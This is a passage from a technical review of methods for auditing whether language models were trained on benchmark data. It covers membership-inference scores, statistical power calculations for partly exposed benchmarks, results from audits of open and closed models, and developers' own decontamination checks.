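
K(i, j) = exp(−γ × squared distance between zᵢ and zⱼ)

Here γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With K for the similarities before fine-tuning and K′ for those after it, the score is:

score = −(1/E) × Σ |K(i, j) × log(K(i, j) / K′(i, j))|

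The sum runs over all pairs, and E is the square root of the sum of the original similarities. With γ = 1, a pair whose squared distance grows from 0.20 to 0.50 contributes 0.82 × 0.30 = 0.25 to the sum. If it grows only to 0.25, the pair contributes 0.04. Because of the minus sign, smaller changes give a higher score, which indicates more contamination.

The score was tested on mixtures of seen and unseen texts in known proportions, to measure how well it ranked them by the fraction seen. The average rank correlation on a Mistral model was 0.990, compared with 0.964 for Min-K%. But the texts came from WikiMIA, BookMIA and a similar collection of research papers. On the first two, blind baselines, which don't use the model at all, can separate members from non-members, so raising the fraction seen also changed the kind of text in the mixture. A score that depended only on the texts could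 have ranked the mixtures just as well. The score is also intended for ranking different benchmarks, which is harder than ranking mixtures from one collection.

Lau and colleagues' test uses only the model's predicted tokens, not their probabilities. They give the model the beginning of a document and record whether its next token matches the real one, then repeat this with excerpts from three similar documents placed before it. On Pythia-410M, the added context made 11 correct predictions wrong and 2 wrong predictions correct in a patent document from the training data, a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it made 1 correct prediction wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct, a score of 1/11, or 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions change, so the method queries up to 16 positions per document, chosen where the preceding words also occur in the added context. An audit of 100 documents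 takes at most 3,200 calls.

On 11 open models, the audit separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.961 for CoDeC. However, the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, and a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen subsets of 16 collections published after the Pile, producing 56 versions.

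| Method | AUC, original datasets | AUC, random exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues' audit | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| zlib ratio | 0.759 | 0.550 |

The random assignment is good evidence that CoDeC and the black-box audit respond to training and not just to differences between datasets. It does not show that they can identify which part of a dataset a model trained on, because each collection was either seen or unseen as a whole. Fine-tuning also leaves a stronger trace than pretraining, which probably explains why Min-K% improved so much.

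Lau and colleagues then audited five large models through commercial interfaces, for a total of about $133. The results were inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, so their scores mostly reflected when they did this. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text that was very likely in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models.

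The researchers suggest that capable models already predict so many tokens correctly that added context changes few predictions. The audit also requires an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this feature for newer models.

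## How many examples an audit needs

When an audit finds no evidence of contamination, either the benchmark is clean or the audit was too weak to detect the problem. Medical researchers have often taken a negative result to mean that a treatment has no effect, without ruling out that the study was too weak to detect one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800. Even if the treatments had differed by a clinically worthwhile amount, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result, no better than declaring a difference at random one time in twenty. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

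*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were also widespread in research on language processing, and that researchers had given little attention to statistical power.

An audit is also harder if the model trained on only some of the benchmark's questions. For example, a crawler might pick up a web page that quotes 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. The earlier arithmetic for dataset inference assumed that the whole suspect set was in the training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports tests of a dataset inference method on models fine-tuned on random parts of a dataset. When 75% of the samples were in the training data, the method missed one model on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed models on every dataset.

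### A partly exposed benchmark as a mixture

In August 2026, in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab and colleagues worked out how an audit's power depends on the exposed fraction, α. They describe the model's behaviour on a partly exposed benchmark as a mixture:

Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

Suppose a membership inference score flags 20% of the questions a model did not see in training and 40% of those it did. If the model trained on a fifth of the benchmark, the score flags 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of the questions. The auditor then has to distinguish that rate from the 20% expected if the model had trained on none of them.

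The quantity ρ measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions:

ρ² = average over unseen questions of (P₁/P₀ − 1)²

The ratio P₁/P₀ is the probability of an outcome on a seen question divided by its probability on an unseen one. In the example, the ratio is 2 for a flag and 0.75 for no flag, so ρ² = 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25, and ρ is 0.5. If training on a question didn't change the probability of either outcome, ρ would be zero.

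An auditor usually works with one score, whose strength Shihab and colleagues call its efficacy:

e = |average score on seen questions − average score on unseen questions| / standard deviation on unseen questions

The flag's efficacy is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5. This equals ρ because the auditor observes only the flag. Efficacy can never exceed ρ, because reducing the model's behaviour to a single score can only lose information. Efficacy is essentially the shift d from the earlier sections. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.64.

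With m questions, detectability depends on this product:

α × ρ × √m

The square root comes from averaging the scores over m questions. Exposure moves the average by α × e standard deviations, and chance moves it by about 1/√m standard deviations. If the exposed fraction halves, the auditor therefore needs four times as many questions.

Adding unexposed questions to an audit therefore weakens it, despite the larger sample. Suppose a model trained on 100 questions and the score has an efficacy of 0.5. If an auditor tests only those questions, the average should rise by 5 standard errors. If the auditor adds 900 unseen questions, the expected rise is only 1.6 standard errors. An auditor who knows that a web page leaked 100 questions should test those separately, provided they were chosen because they were on the page and not because of their scores.

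When a model has memorised a few benchmark questions very strongly, a statistic called higher criticism may work better than the average score, because it measures an excess of extreme scores instead of a shift in the average. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the limits of detection for a broad class of mixtures and show that higher criticism reaches them.

### The power bound and the planning formula

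The mixture model gives an upper limit on the power of any test, however clever. For a test with a false positive rate of 5%:

power ≤ 0.05 + ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

The proof starts from one question's likelihood ratio between a benchmark with exposed fraction α and a clean one. On a clean benchmark, the average of its square is 1 + α²ρ². If the questions are independent, these factors multiply, which gives the exponent m. A standard inequality then limits how far a test's power can exceed its false positive rate.

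If a model trained on about three of the 30 problems in a competition such as AIME, α is 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, α²ρ² is 0.0025, and 1.0025³⁰ is about 1.078. Half the square root of 0.078 is 0.14, so no test can have more than about 19% power. The true figure is probably lower, since a large-sample approximation gives the best test about 9% power. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing about exposure of this size from a clean result on such a benchmark.

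The bound rules out audits that are too small, but it doesn't show how many questions are enough. For a test based on the average score, the planning formula for 80% power at the 5% level is:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

The 2.486 is the sum of two distances in standard errors. The average must be 1.645 standard errors above its clean value to count as a detection, and the expected shift must be another 0.84 larger for four out of five audits to reach that threshold. With an efficacy of 0.5, the formula gives about 25 questions if the model trained on all of them, about 620 if it trained on a fifth, and about 2,500 if it trained on a tenth.

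Shihab and colleagues also solve the formula for the smallest exposed fraction that an audit of a given size can detect with 80% power. The AUC column below assumes normal distributions with equal variance.

| Efficacy | Approximate AUC | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
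| 0.50 | 0.64 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"Not detectable" means that the audit would fall short of 80% power even if the model had trained on every question.

These numbers assume that the auditor knows exactly how the model scores unseen questions. In practice, the auditor estimates this from a reference set of n questions, which adds noise. If the planning formula gives M questions, the number required becomes:

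m = M × n / (n − M)

When M is as large as n, no number of suspect questions is enough, because the reference average alone is too noisy. For example, with 250 reference questions and an efficacy of 0.5, an audit cannot reach 80% power unless the model trained on more than about 31% of the benchmark. Questions that share a source passage also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions, as in the earlier example of several passages from one blog post.

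The AUCs from OLMo-Detect give a rough idea of realistic efficacies. The unlabelled scores average 0.58, which is equivalent to an efficacy of about 0.29, so an auditor would need about 1,900 questions to detect that a model had trained on a fifth of them. For GSM8K, where the AUC is 0.88, the formula gives fewer than 60 questions.

Text from ordinary pretraining can leave an even weaker signal. Nik Khah looked up how often each of 747 sentences from novels occurred in the training corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia, then ran every sentence through a model from each family. If copies matter, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should have a lower loss on it, and comparing two models on the same sentence removes most differences in difficulty between sentences. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08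 for models of about 7 billion parameters, so the number of copies accounted for less than 1% of the variation. This result compares degrees of exposure rather than seen with unseen text, so it isn't an efficacy, but it suggests that the top rows of the table are relevant to accidental leaks.

### What held and what failed in the experiments

Shihab and colleagues tested whether an auditor can predict power in advance. They measured efficacy on one half of a collection of known members and non-members, then simulated audits of various sizes and exposed fractions on the other half. Across six combinations of model and text source, the predictions accounted for 83% to 98% of the variation in observed power (R²). The average error was 3 to 11 percentage points, but it rose to 6 to 25 points for audits with power between 20% and 90%, where a planner most needs accuracy.

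In all six combinations, the members and non-members came from different sources, and a blind classifier could separate them with an AUC of about 0.95. The result therefore supports only the calculation of power from efficacy, which holds whatever causes the efficacy.

The researchers then created better-matched settings. They took 1,400 texts from Wikipedia or a news collection, chose half at random, and trained a small model further on four copies of each chosen text. Six models and two sources gave 12 settings, nine of which passed their checks for text differences and false positives. They used the planning formula to choose a sample size for detecting an exposed fraction of one fifth, then ran the audit many times.

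The formula prescribed too few texts in all nine settings. The audits should have had 80% power, but they had between 1% and 74%. The researchers also tried a planner that repeatedly simulates audits by drawing from the known members and non-members and applying the same test the auditor will use. It looks for the smallest audit size that reaches 80% power with some allowance for error, then confirms that size on data it has not used. The table compares the two methods in four of the settings.

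| Model, all on Wikipedia text | Formula: texts and resulting power | Simulation: texts and resulting power |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 14 texts, 67% | 30 texts, 84% |
| GPT-2 | 31 texts, 69% | 104 texts, 92% |
| Pythia-160M | 72 texts, 74% | 120 texts, 89% |
| Pythia-70M | 22 texts, 1% | No recommendation |

In the eight settings where the planner made a recommendation, power was between 79% and 92%, but the audits were typically 36% larger than necessary. The planner made no recommendation for Pythia-70M, which was correct because the score that worked best on the first part of the data did not work on the rest.

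Efficacy changed little between the two halves of the data in the earlier matched experiments, so a poor estimate of it is unlikely to be the main problem. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from both the formula's assumption that average scores follow a bell curve, which is least accurate for small samples, and their use of a conservative test. They did not determine how much each contributed.

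The bell curve can make the formula give far too few questions. Suppose a model recites 1% of the questions it has seen and 0.01% of those it has not. The efficacy of recitation is then 0.99, so the formula gives seven questions for a fully exposed benchmark. But the model has only a 7% chance of reciting at least one of those seven, and the auditor would need about 160 questions to have an 80% chance of seeing a recitation.

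The formula may work better when the signal is weak and the sample is large, as in most benchmark audits, but there is little evidence on this. In the nine valid settings, efficacies were between 1.7 and 3.5, far higher than most implied by the AUCs in earlier sections. On SQuAD questions, with similar training, efficacies were only about 0.5 to 0.6, which is too low to detect an exposed fraction of one fifth with 250 reference questions, whatever the sample size. In one round of experiments, the test also flagged clean sets 29% and 57% of the time in two of the three SQuAD settings, instead of the intended 5%.

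### How the form of the leak affects the signal

How well the test works also depends on how the benchmark entered the training data. Shihab and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model for 400 more steps on data that included SQuAD questions, with four copies of each. They tested four forms of insertion: the exact text, a paraphrase, the same words in shuffled order, and the answer alone. For each of five random seeds, they also trained a control model on the same data without the insertions.

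The contrast in the next table is the gap in a loss-based score between inserted and held-out questions, minus the same gap in the control model. This subtraction removes any difference between the two groups that exists without the insertions.

| Inserted text | Average contrast over five seeds |
|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 |
| Answer alone | −0.01 |

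The order of the first three was the same for every seed. The paraphrases stayed fairly close to the originals. Each had to keep the answer word for word and could share up to 60% of its vocabulary with the original question. The paraphrase result therefore does not show that such scores can detect looser semantic duplicates.

Without the control, the answer-only score seemed to have a small efficacy of 0.19, but the control model showed a gap of the same size. An auditor who compared exposed and held-out questions in a single model could have mistaken the gap for a weak sign of contamination.

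An audit needs many more questions when the exposure is weaker. In an initial run with three seeds, the best score had an efficacy of 0.74 for exact copies and 0.34 for shuffled ones. If the model trained on a fifth of the benchmark, the planning formula gives about 280 questions for exact copies and 1,300 for shuffled ones. None of the audits tried with shuffled copies reached 80% power.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from wording. The researchers inserted 200 questions in each of the other forms but only 138 paraphrases, because they rejected paraphrases that failed their quality checks. The forms also differ in length. After correction for multiple comparisons, no single difference between neighbouring forms was significant. All the results come from one very small model and one benchmark, and larger models may retain more of a question's meaning when its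 wording changes.

### Bounding the exposed fraction

An auditor who can't detect contamination may still want to know how much there could be. Shihab and colleagues derive a guaranteed lower bound on the exposed fraction, using a score between 0 and 1 and separate samples of known members and non-members. Without sampling error, the exposed fraction would be:

α = (average on the benchmark − average on non-members) / (average on members − average on non-members)

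If members' scores average 0.60, non-members' 0.40 and the benchmark's 0.44, the estimated share of the benchmark in the training data is (0.44 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40), or one fifth. To allow for sampling error, the method subtracts a safety margin from the numerator and adds another to the denominator. The result is a lower bound that exceeds the true share in at most 5% of audits, whatever the distribution of the scores.

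This guarantee makes the method very insensitive. With 512 suspect questions and 250 non-members, the margin subtracted from the top is about 0.17. The largest difference between members and non-members in the relevant experiments was 0.26, so training on one fifth of the benchmark would raise its average by only 0.05. The bound was zero in every experiment. A bound of zero doesn't indicate whether a model trained on the benchmark, though a bound above zero would be strong evidence that it did. To certify that a model had trained on 10% to 20% of a benchmark, the auditor would need between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

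When an audit finds no sign that the model was trained on the benchmark, an upper limit on the effect is more useful than a report that the effect was not significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, and conclude that it is absent only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range. A project in cancer biology had counted 11 of 15 replications of null results as successes because neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect. Under a generous equivalence test, only four of the 15 qualified, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

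A benchmark auditor can apply the same idea to the exposed fraction. If the auditor knows the efficacy and the average score on unseen questions, the approximate 95% upper limit is:

upper limit on α = (observed shift + 1.645/√m) / e

Suppose the benchmark's average is 0.01 standard deviations above the clean value and the efficacy is 0.5. With 100 questions, the model could have trained on up to 35% of the benchmark, and with 1,000, up to 12%. Ruling out training on 5% of the benchmark would take about 4,300 questions, even if the average matched the clean value.

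The fraction of leaked questions that counts as negligible can depend on how close the compared models' scores are. If a model trained on 5% of the questions, memorising their answers can add at most 5 percentage points to its accuracy. That may not matter when two models are 20 points apart, but it could reverse their ranking when they are 2 points apart.

### Why outsiders usually cannot estimate efficacy

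All these calculations require the efficacy for the model under audit. To measure it, an auditor needs questions the model was trained on, questions it wasn't, and good reason to think that both sets resemble the benchmark. The first set should also have entered the training data in the same way the benchmark is suspected to have entered it. The developer of a closed model may be able to assemble such sets from its records, but an outsider usually cannot.

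The benchmark's membership scores alone cannot separate the exposed fraction from the score's efficacy, because their average depends only on the product of the two. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that the model trained on every question and the efficacy is 0.1, or that it trained on a fifth of them and the efficacy is 0.5. A shift near zero could likewise mean little exposure or a weak score.

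The full distribution of scores contains more information than the average. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) uses the distribution to estimate the exposed fraction without any known members. The method generates synthetic non-members and looks for the mixture of members and non-members that best explains how the suspect set's scores differ from the synthetic set's. On one image generator, the average error was 0.058 with 1,000 suspect images. The method still needs assumptions about how members' scores are distributed, and the paper tests it only on image models. For text, it would also have to overcome the distortions that synthetic reference sets introduce.

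Efficacy estimates from open models vary too much for an auditor to borrow one safely. In one round of Shihab and colleagues' experiments, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had an efficacy of 4.6 on Wikipedia text and 0.5 on SQuAD questions. Because the required sample size depends on the square of efficacy, an audit planned with the first figure would be about 80 times too small for the second case. Famous texts that a closed model has certainly seen are no better as a guide, because the model may have trained on thousands of copies.

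Privacy researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether a model reveals personal records. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) consider a test of 1,000 training records that wrongly flags one unseen record in a thousand. If the test catches every record that leaks, it can reliably detect leakage once about 0.7% of the records leak. If it catches only a tenth of them, this minimum rises to 6.8%. Brännvall and colleagues argue that researchers must try the test on cases with known leakage before they can state the minimum.

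One suggestion is to insert artificial records, known as canaries, into the training data and measure how many the test finds. A developer could do this with unpublished benchmark-style questions, keeping a random half out of training for comparison. The result would apply to that model and training stage, but it would still rest on the assumption that real leaks behave like the inserted questions.

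An outsider without the developer's help can report what the audit would have detected under several assumed efficacies. For example, an audit of 1,000 questions might have 80% power to detect an exposed fraction of 16% if the efficacy is 0.5, but the fraction would have to be 79% for the same power if the efficacy is 0.1. It is unclear whether efficacies measured on research models can predict where real audits fail. Shihab and colleagues planned to test this against the 335 evaluations by Zarzecki and colleagues, but had not yet done so.

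## What happens when the tests audit real benchmarks

Few public benchmarks have the private, matching reference set that dataset inference needs, so auditors usually use the published splits instead. They treat the training split as the suspect set and the test split as the reference set. This assumes that the two splits match and that the model never saw the test questions, and either assumption can be false.

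### The test split as a reference set

With the test split as the reference, the gap in average scores has three parts:

gap = effect of training on the training split − effect of training on the test split + difference between the texts

Suppose the texts match perfectly and training on either split shifts that split's scores by 0.2 standard deviations. An auditor who suspects the test split can swap the two splits' roles, which reverses the sign of the gap. With enough questions, the audits would give the following results.

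| Splits the model trained on | Gap | Audit of the training split | Audit of the test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Clean, correct | Clean, correct |
| Training split only | 0.2 | Detected | Clean, correct |
| Test split only | −0.2 | Clean, correct | Detected |
| Both | 0 | Missed | Missed |

The audit detects training on the test split only if the developer did not also train on the training split. A developer is unlikely to train on the test split alone, because developers use training splits openly. The method is therefore best at detecting training on the training split, which most developers would admit to.

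If the training questions are also easier by 0.2 standard deviations, every gap in the table rises by 0.2, and a model trained on neither split appears to have been trained on the benchmark.

A leaked test split is a realistic possibility. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of OLMo 2's 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens come from DCLM-Baseline, the web corpus in which Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of their sampled MMLU test questions. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the corpus, reports that removing the matched MMLU questions before training a 7-billion-parameter model did not lower its MMLU score. The leak may have had little effect on scores, but it makes MMLU's test split a doubtful "unseen" reference for any model trained on that corpus. *FLUX* (2026) reports the same problem in a smaller corpus, with 322 matches to MMLU items in a pool of about 62 million documents.

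### An audit of 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues tried three methods on 25 models with known training data: dataset inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which uses synthetic references, and CoDeC, which puts another example from the same dataset before each question. They changed dataset inference to combine four membership scores instead of 52, fit the linear model on 250 texts per side and run the t-test on about 1,000. They kept the usual thresholds of a p-value below 0.1 for dataset inference, and 80% and 60% for CoDeC, with scores in between counted as uncertain.

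The first test was the replication on Pythia described earlier, which used four parts of the Pile and four model sizes. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, counting both training and unseen texts. Its only errors were in failing to detect the Common Crawl training pages, with p-values of 0.95 or higher. The paper states that the method separated the splits correctly at every model size, but its results contradict this. CoDeC scored above 80% on every set, seen or unseen, so it was right half the time. On the parliamentary debates, the unseen texts scored slightly higher than the training texts.

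The Pile's splits are close to random, which suits dataset inference. Benchmarks were a harder test. The researchers used the post-trained 1-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, which had trained on GSM8K's training split. The researchers labeled GSM8K's test split and both splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, as data the models had not trained on.

Dataset inference flagged the GSM8K, MMLU and DROP training splits on all three models. The six positive results for MMLU and DROP were wrong, but an auditor without access to the training records could not have told that from the results. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these false positives arose because the splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

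Hidden contamination is a less likely explanation for the six errors, because Ai2 filtered FLAN, a large collection of instruction data, before using it. The filter removed every document that shared at least 10% of its word sequences with a training, validation or test example from Ai2's evaluation tasks. The MMLU labels are less certain, because *Gaperon* reports verbatim MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data. But if those are test questions, they would make the reference set look more like training data, which would make a false alarm on the training split less likely.

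The correct GSM8K result also came under conditions that made detection easier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that Ai2 included the training split in mid-training, along with 7,924 copies with changed numbers and a version rewritten by another model. Ai2 then used the training split again for reinforcement learning. GSM8K is unusually easy to detect even without this repeated exposure.

CoDeC nevertheless failed to detect training on the GSM8K training split in two of the three models. That split scored 86% on the smallest model, 56% on the middle one and 17% on the largest. The test split scored above 80% on the middle model, so CoDeC indicated that this model had been trained on the test split but not on the training split, which is the reverse of what happened.

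### Medical and Polish models

The next two groups of models had been fine-tuned for a particular field or language. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions, and labelled both training splits as seen. Dataset inference detected the MedMCQA training split on four of them but missed the MedQA training split on all seven, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.99. The trace of training may have been too weak, or MedQA's test questions may be easier for a model to predict, which would cancel the effect. The results don't show which explanation is right. CoDeC was right in 11 of 28 cases.

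The Polish models, the PLLuM family, allow a better experiment because they include versions from before and after each stage of tuning. The data came from three collections: automatically produced instructions, manually produced instructions, and alignment data, which developers use to steer a model towards preferred answers. Dataset inference flagged the training part of the alignment data on all 11 models, with p-values that round to zero. Only three of the 11 had trained on it, and five of the others were base models that had not gone through any of this tuning.

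Those base models are a control that most audits lack, and without them the p-values would have looked like three clear successes. The two parts of the alignment data score differently even on a model that has seen neither, so the three correct detections are no evidence that the method works.

On the two instruction collections, the errors were false negatives instead. Six models had trained on both collections, and dataset inference detected one of the 12 cases. The researchers had cut the larger part of each collection to match the smaller one, which left about 1,600 automatic and 1,150 manual examples per part. A test on samples of that size can easily miss a weak signal.

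### Synthetic references at benchmark size

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does not need the published splits to match, but its generator has little text to learn from when the dataset is a benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues measured the effect by running the method twice on the four parts of the Pile. In the first run, they trained the generator on about 2,000 samples per part. In the second, they used the reference texts that Zhao and colleagues released with the original method, whose generator was trained on nearly all of each part.

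| | About 2,000 samples | Nearly all the data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the text-only classifier | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Training sets detected | 0 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Unseen sets wrongly flagged | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Correct verdicts | 12 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

In the first run, a classifier could recognise the generated endings from the text alone, and the membership scores added little. They raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.93 on unseen Hacker News threads, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 on the Hacker News training texts. The method therefore flagged the unseen threads at every model size and missed the training texts.

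More data probably explains much of the improvement, but the generated endings also differed in length, and a longer ending gives a classifier more to recognise. The endings were 128 tokens long in the first run and only part of a 32- or 64-token snippet in the second.

Even the second run did not detect Common Crawl or Stack Exchange at any model size. Zhao and colleagues had detected Stack Exchange on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model (p < 0.001), but Zarzecki and colleagues, using the same reference texts, got a p-value of 0.25 on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The result seems to depend heavily on settings, such as the choice of membership scores, that an auditor has to fix without knowing whether the model was trained on the data.

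On OLMo 2, the method classified 14 of 15 cases as "not trained on". In the other case, it correctly detected that the largest model had been trained on GSM8K's training split. The p-value was 0.06, which counts as a detection only because the researchers had raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1, partly in response to high p-values for known training data.

### How good is 60%?

Zarzecki and colleagues count 201 correct outcomes in 335 evaluations, or 60%, and conclude that current methods are not reliable enough to verify exposure to a benchmark. The conclusion is sound, but the 60% should be compared with a baseline. In 220 of the evaluations, the model had not trained on the data, so an auditor who ran no test and always answered "not trained on" would have been right 66% of the time.

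| Method | Correct | Correct if the answer were always "not trained on" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Total | 201 of 335 | 220 of 335 |

For OLMo 2, the constant answer gets 15 of 18 right. Dataset inference got 12, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 13 and CoDeC 9.

How missing results are counted slightly affects this comparison. GSM8K's test split was too small for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, so the method gave no verdict on it for any of the three models. The OLMo 2 results in effect count these three missing verdicts as errors, listing the method as correct in 13 of 18 cases, while the overall total of 335 excludes them. In the 15 cases where the method ran, it was right 13 times, and the constant answer would have been right 12 times.

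Uncertain CoDeC scores also count as errors, which is harsh for a method that allows inconclusive answers. On the OLMo 2 and Polish models, 19 of its 84 scores fell in the uncertain range, between 60% and 80%. Leaving these out raises CoDeC's success rate from 52% to 68%. Always giving the same answer still does better, with 53 of the remaining 65 correct (82%).

Always answering "not trained on" is useless as an audit, of course, because it never detects anything. Overall accuracy mixes missed contamination with false alarms, so separate rates are more informative. For dataset inference, they are:

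| What the method tested | Flagged as trained on |
|---|---|
| Training splits the model had trained on | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Training splits the model had not trained on | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Test and validation splits | 0 of 72 |

The method flagged training splits the model had never seen slightly more often than those it had trained on. It appears reliable only because it never flagged a test or validation split. Training on those splits is the contamination that matters most, but by the researchers' labels, no model in the audit had done so. The audit's 72 correct negatives therefore do not show that the method would detect a leaked test set.

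These rates would change with a different choice of datasets. All 14 false alarms come from three datasets (MMLU, DROP and the Polish alignment data), and the models within a family resemble one another. Leaving out the Pile, where 12 of the 23 detections occurred, lowers the detection rate to 11 of 32.

On OLMo 2, CoDeC gave pretraining sources the highest average scores, followed by post-training datasets and then benchmarks used only for evaluation. The groups overlap too much to judge any one benchmark by its score, so the researchers suggest the more modest use of running many models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

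### Models with undisclosed training data

Zarzecki and colleagues then tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, three of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and two of Meta's Llama 3.2. Dataset inference flagged most families on at least some of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP. It flagged every family except Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training split, and Gemma 3 also had consistently lower CoDeC scores. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split.

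The evidence for this is thin. On models with known training data, dataset inference failed to flag 52% of the training splits a model had been trained on and 42% of those it had not, so the absence of a flag is no evidence that a model is clean. GSM8K is a more favourable case, because the method flagged its training split on all three OLMo 2 models, but those models share a recipe that used the questions in several forms. Gemma 3 could have been trained on fewer copies, on reworded problems, or through reinforcement learning on the problems, and any of these could leave too faint a trace to detect. Low CoDeC scores do not rule out training either, because the largest OLMo 2 model scored 17% on the same questions after training on them.

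The positive results for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 are just as hard to interpret. The MMLU and DROP flags could come from the same differences between splits that caused false alarms on OLMo 2. For GSM8K, the audit did not check a model known not to have trained on it, though Pythia could fill that role. If dataset inference also flags GSM8K's training split on Pythia, the flags on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 tell us little about whether those models trained on it. If it does not, those flags and the contrast with Gemma 3 become more informative. The check would be quick, since an average run of dataset inference took about 12 minutes.

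### What developers check for themselves

Developers can search their own training data directly, but many publish little about it. For *Benchmark Contamination*, two outside coders read 38 system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluation reports, and examined the first capability score in each. Only 5% of the documents fully described what anyone had done about direct leakage of the test items, and 21% mentioned it at all. The coders agreed on this question for 69% of the documents they both coded in the main round, so the percentages are approximate.

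Some model reports from 2026 are much more specific. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of all the model's training data for sequences of eight words or word pieces that also occur in benchmark items. The developers removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents and logged every deleted line. They searched only for items from the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so the search doesn't show whether the data contains items from other benchmarks. They also state that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

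To catch reworded items, the pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also compares texts by meaning. It computes embeddings of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, finds benchmark questions with similar embeddings, and has another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge whether the training text in each close pair would contaminate the benchmark.

The judge matters because similarity alone is a poor guide to contamination. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined a sample of training items that a simple filter had deleted because their similarity to a benchmark question was at least 0.80, and found that 88% of the deletions were mistakes. The number of items a developer removed is therefore a poor measure of how contaminated the data was, unless the developer also estimates the filter's error rate.

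A thorough search can still cover only part of a model's training data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) removed 4,187 examples from its fine-tuning data and ran the same check on its reinforcement learning questions. But it started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which had already been pretrained, and searching the added data can't reveal what the pretraining data contained. The paper acknowledges that its filters cannot rule out all leakage.

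*IronLLM* (2026) also estimates how much overlap affects scores. Its developers removed the overlapping questions they found and tested the model again. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points. This estimate is more useful to a reader than a count of matches, but any overlaps the developers missed are still in the "cleaned" benchmarks, and 2.5 points can be enough to reorder closely ranked models.

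Developers can also use a benchmark without training on its text, and a membership test cannot detect this. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of published model documents, found that a Nemotron training configuration used a version of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench to monitor reinforcement learning, while Nemotron's developers also reported LiveCodeBench-style results. Using a benchmark to choose between versions of a model can raise its score even if no question enters the training data. Ai2 disclosed that it used 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to choose OLMo 2's mid-training data, and it reported the base models' final scores on the other 1,119.

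### Who can verify the checks

Some errors come from wrong assumptions about which data needs checking. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an overlap check that covered most of the data sources but skipped one, which the researchers believed they used only for evaluation. They had drawn both training data and a logic test from it, and 175 of the test's 450 items shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. Removing those items changed the scores of different versions of the model by between 0.7 and 22.2 points. The researchers found the error themselves, but readers could not have found it from the first check.

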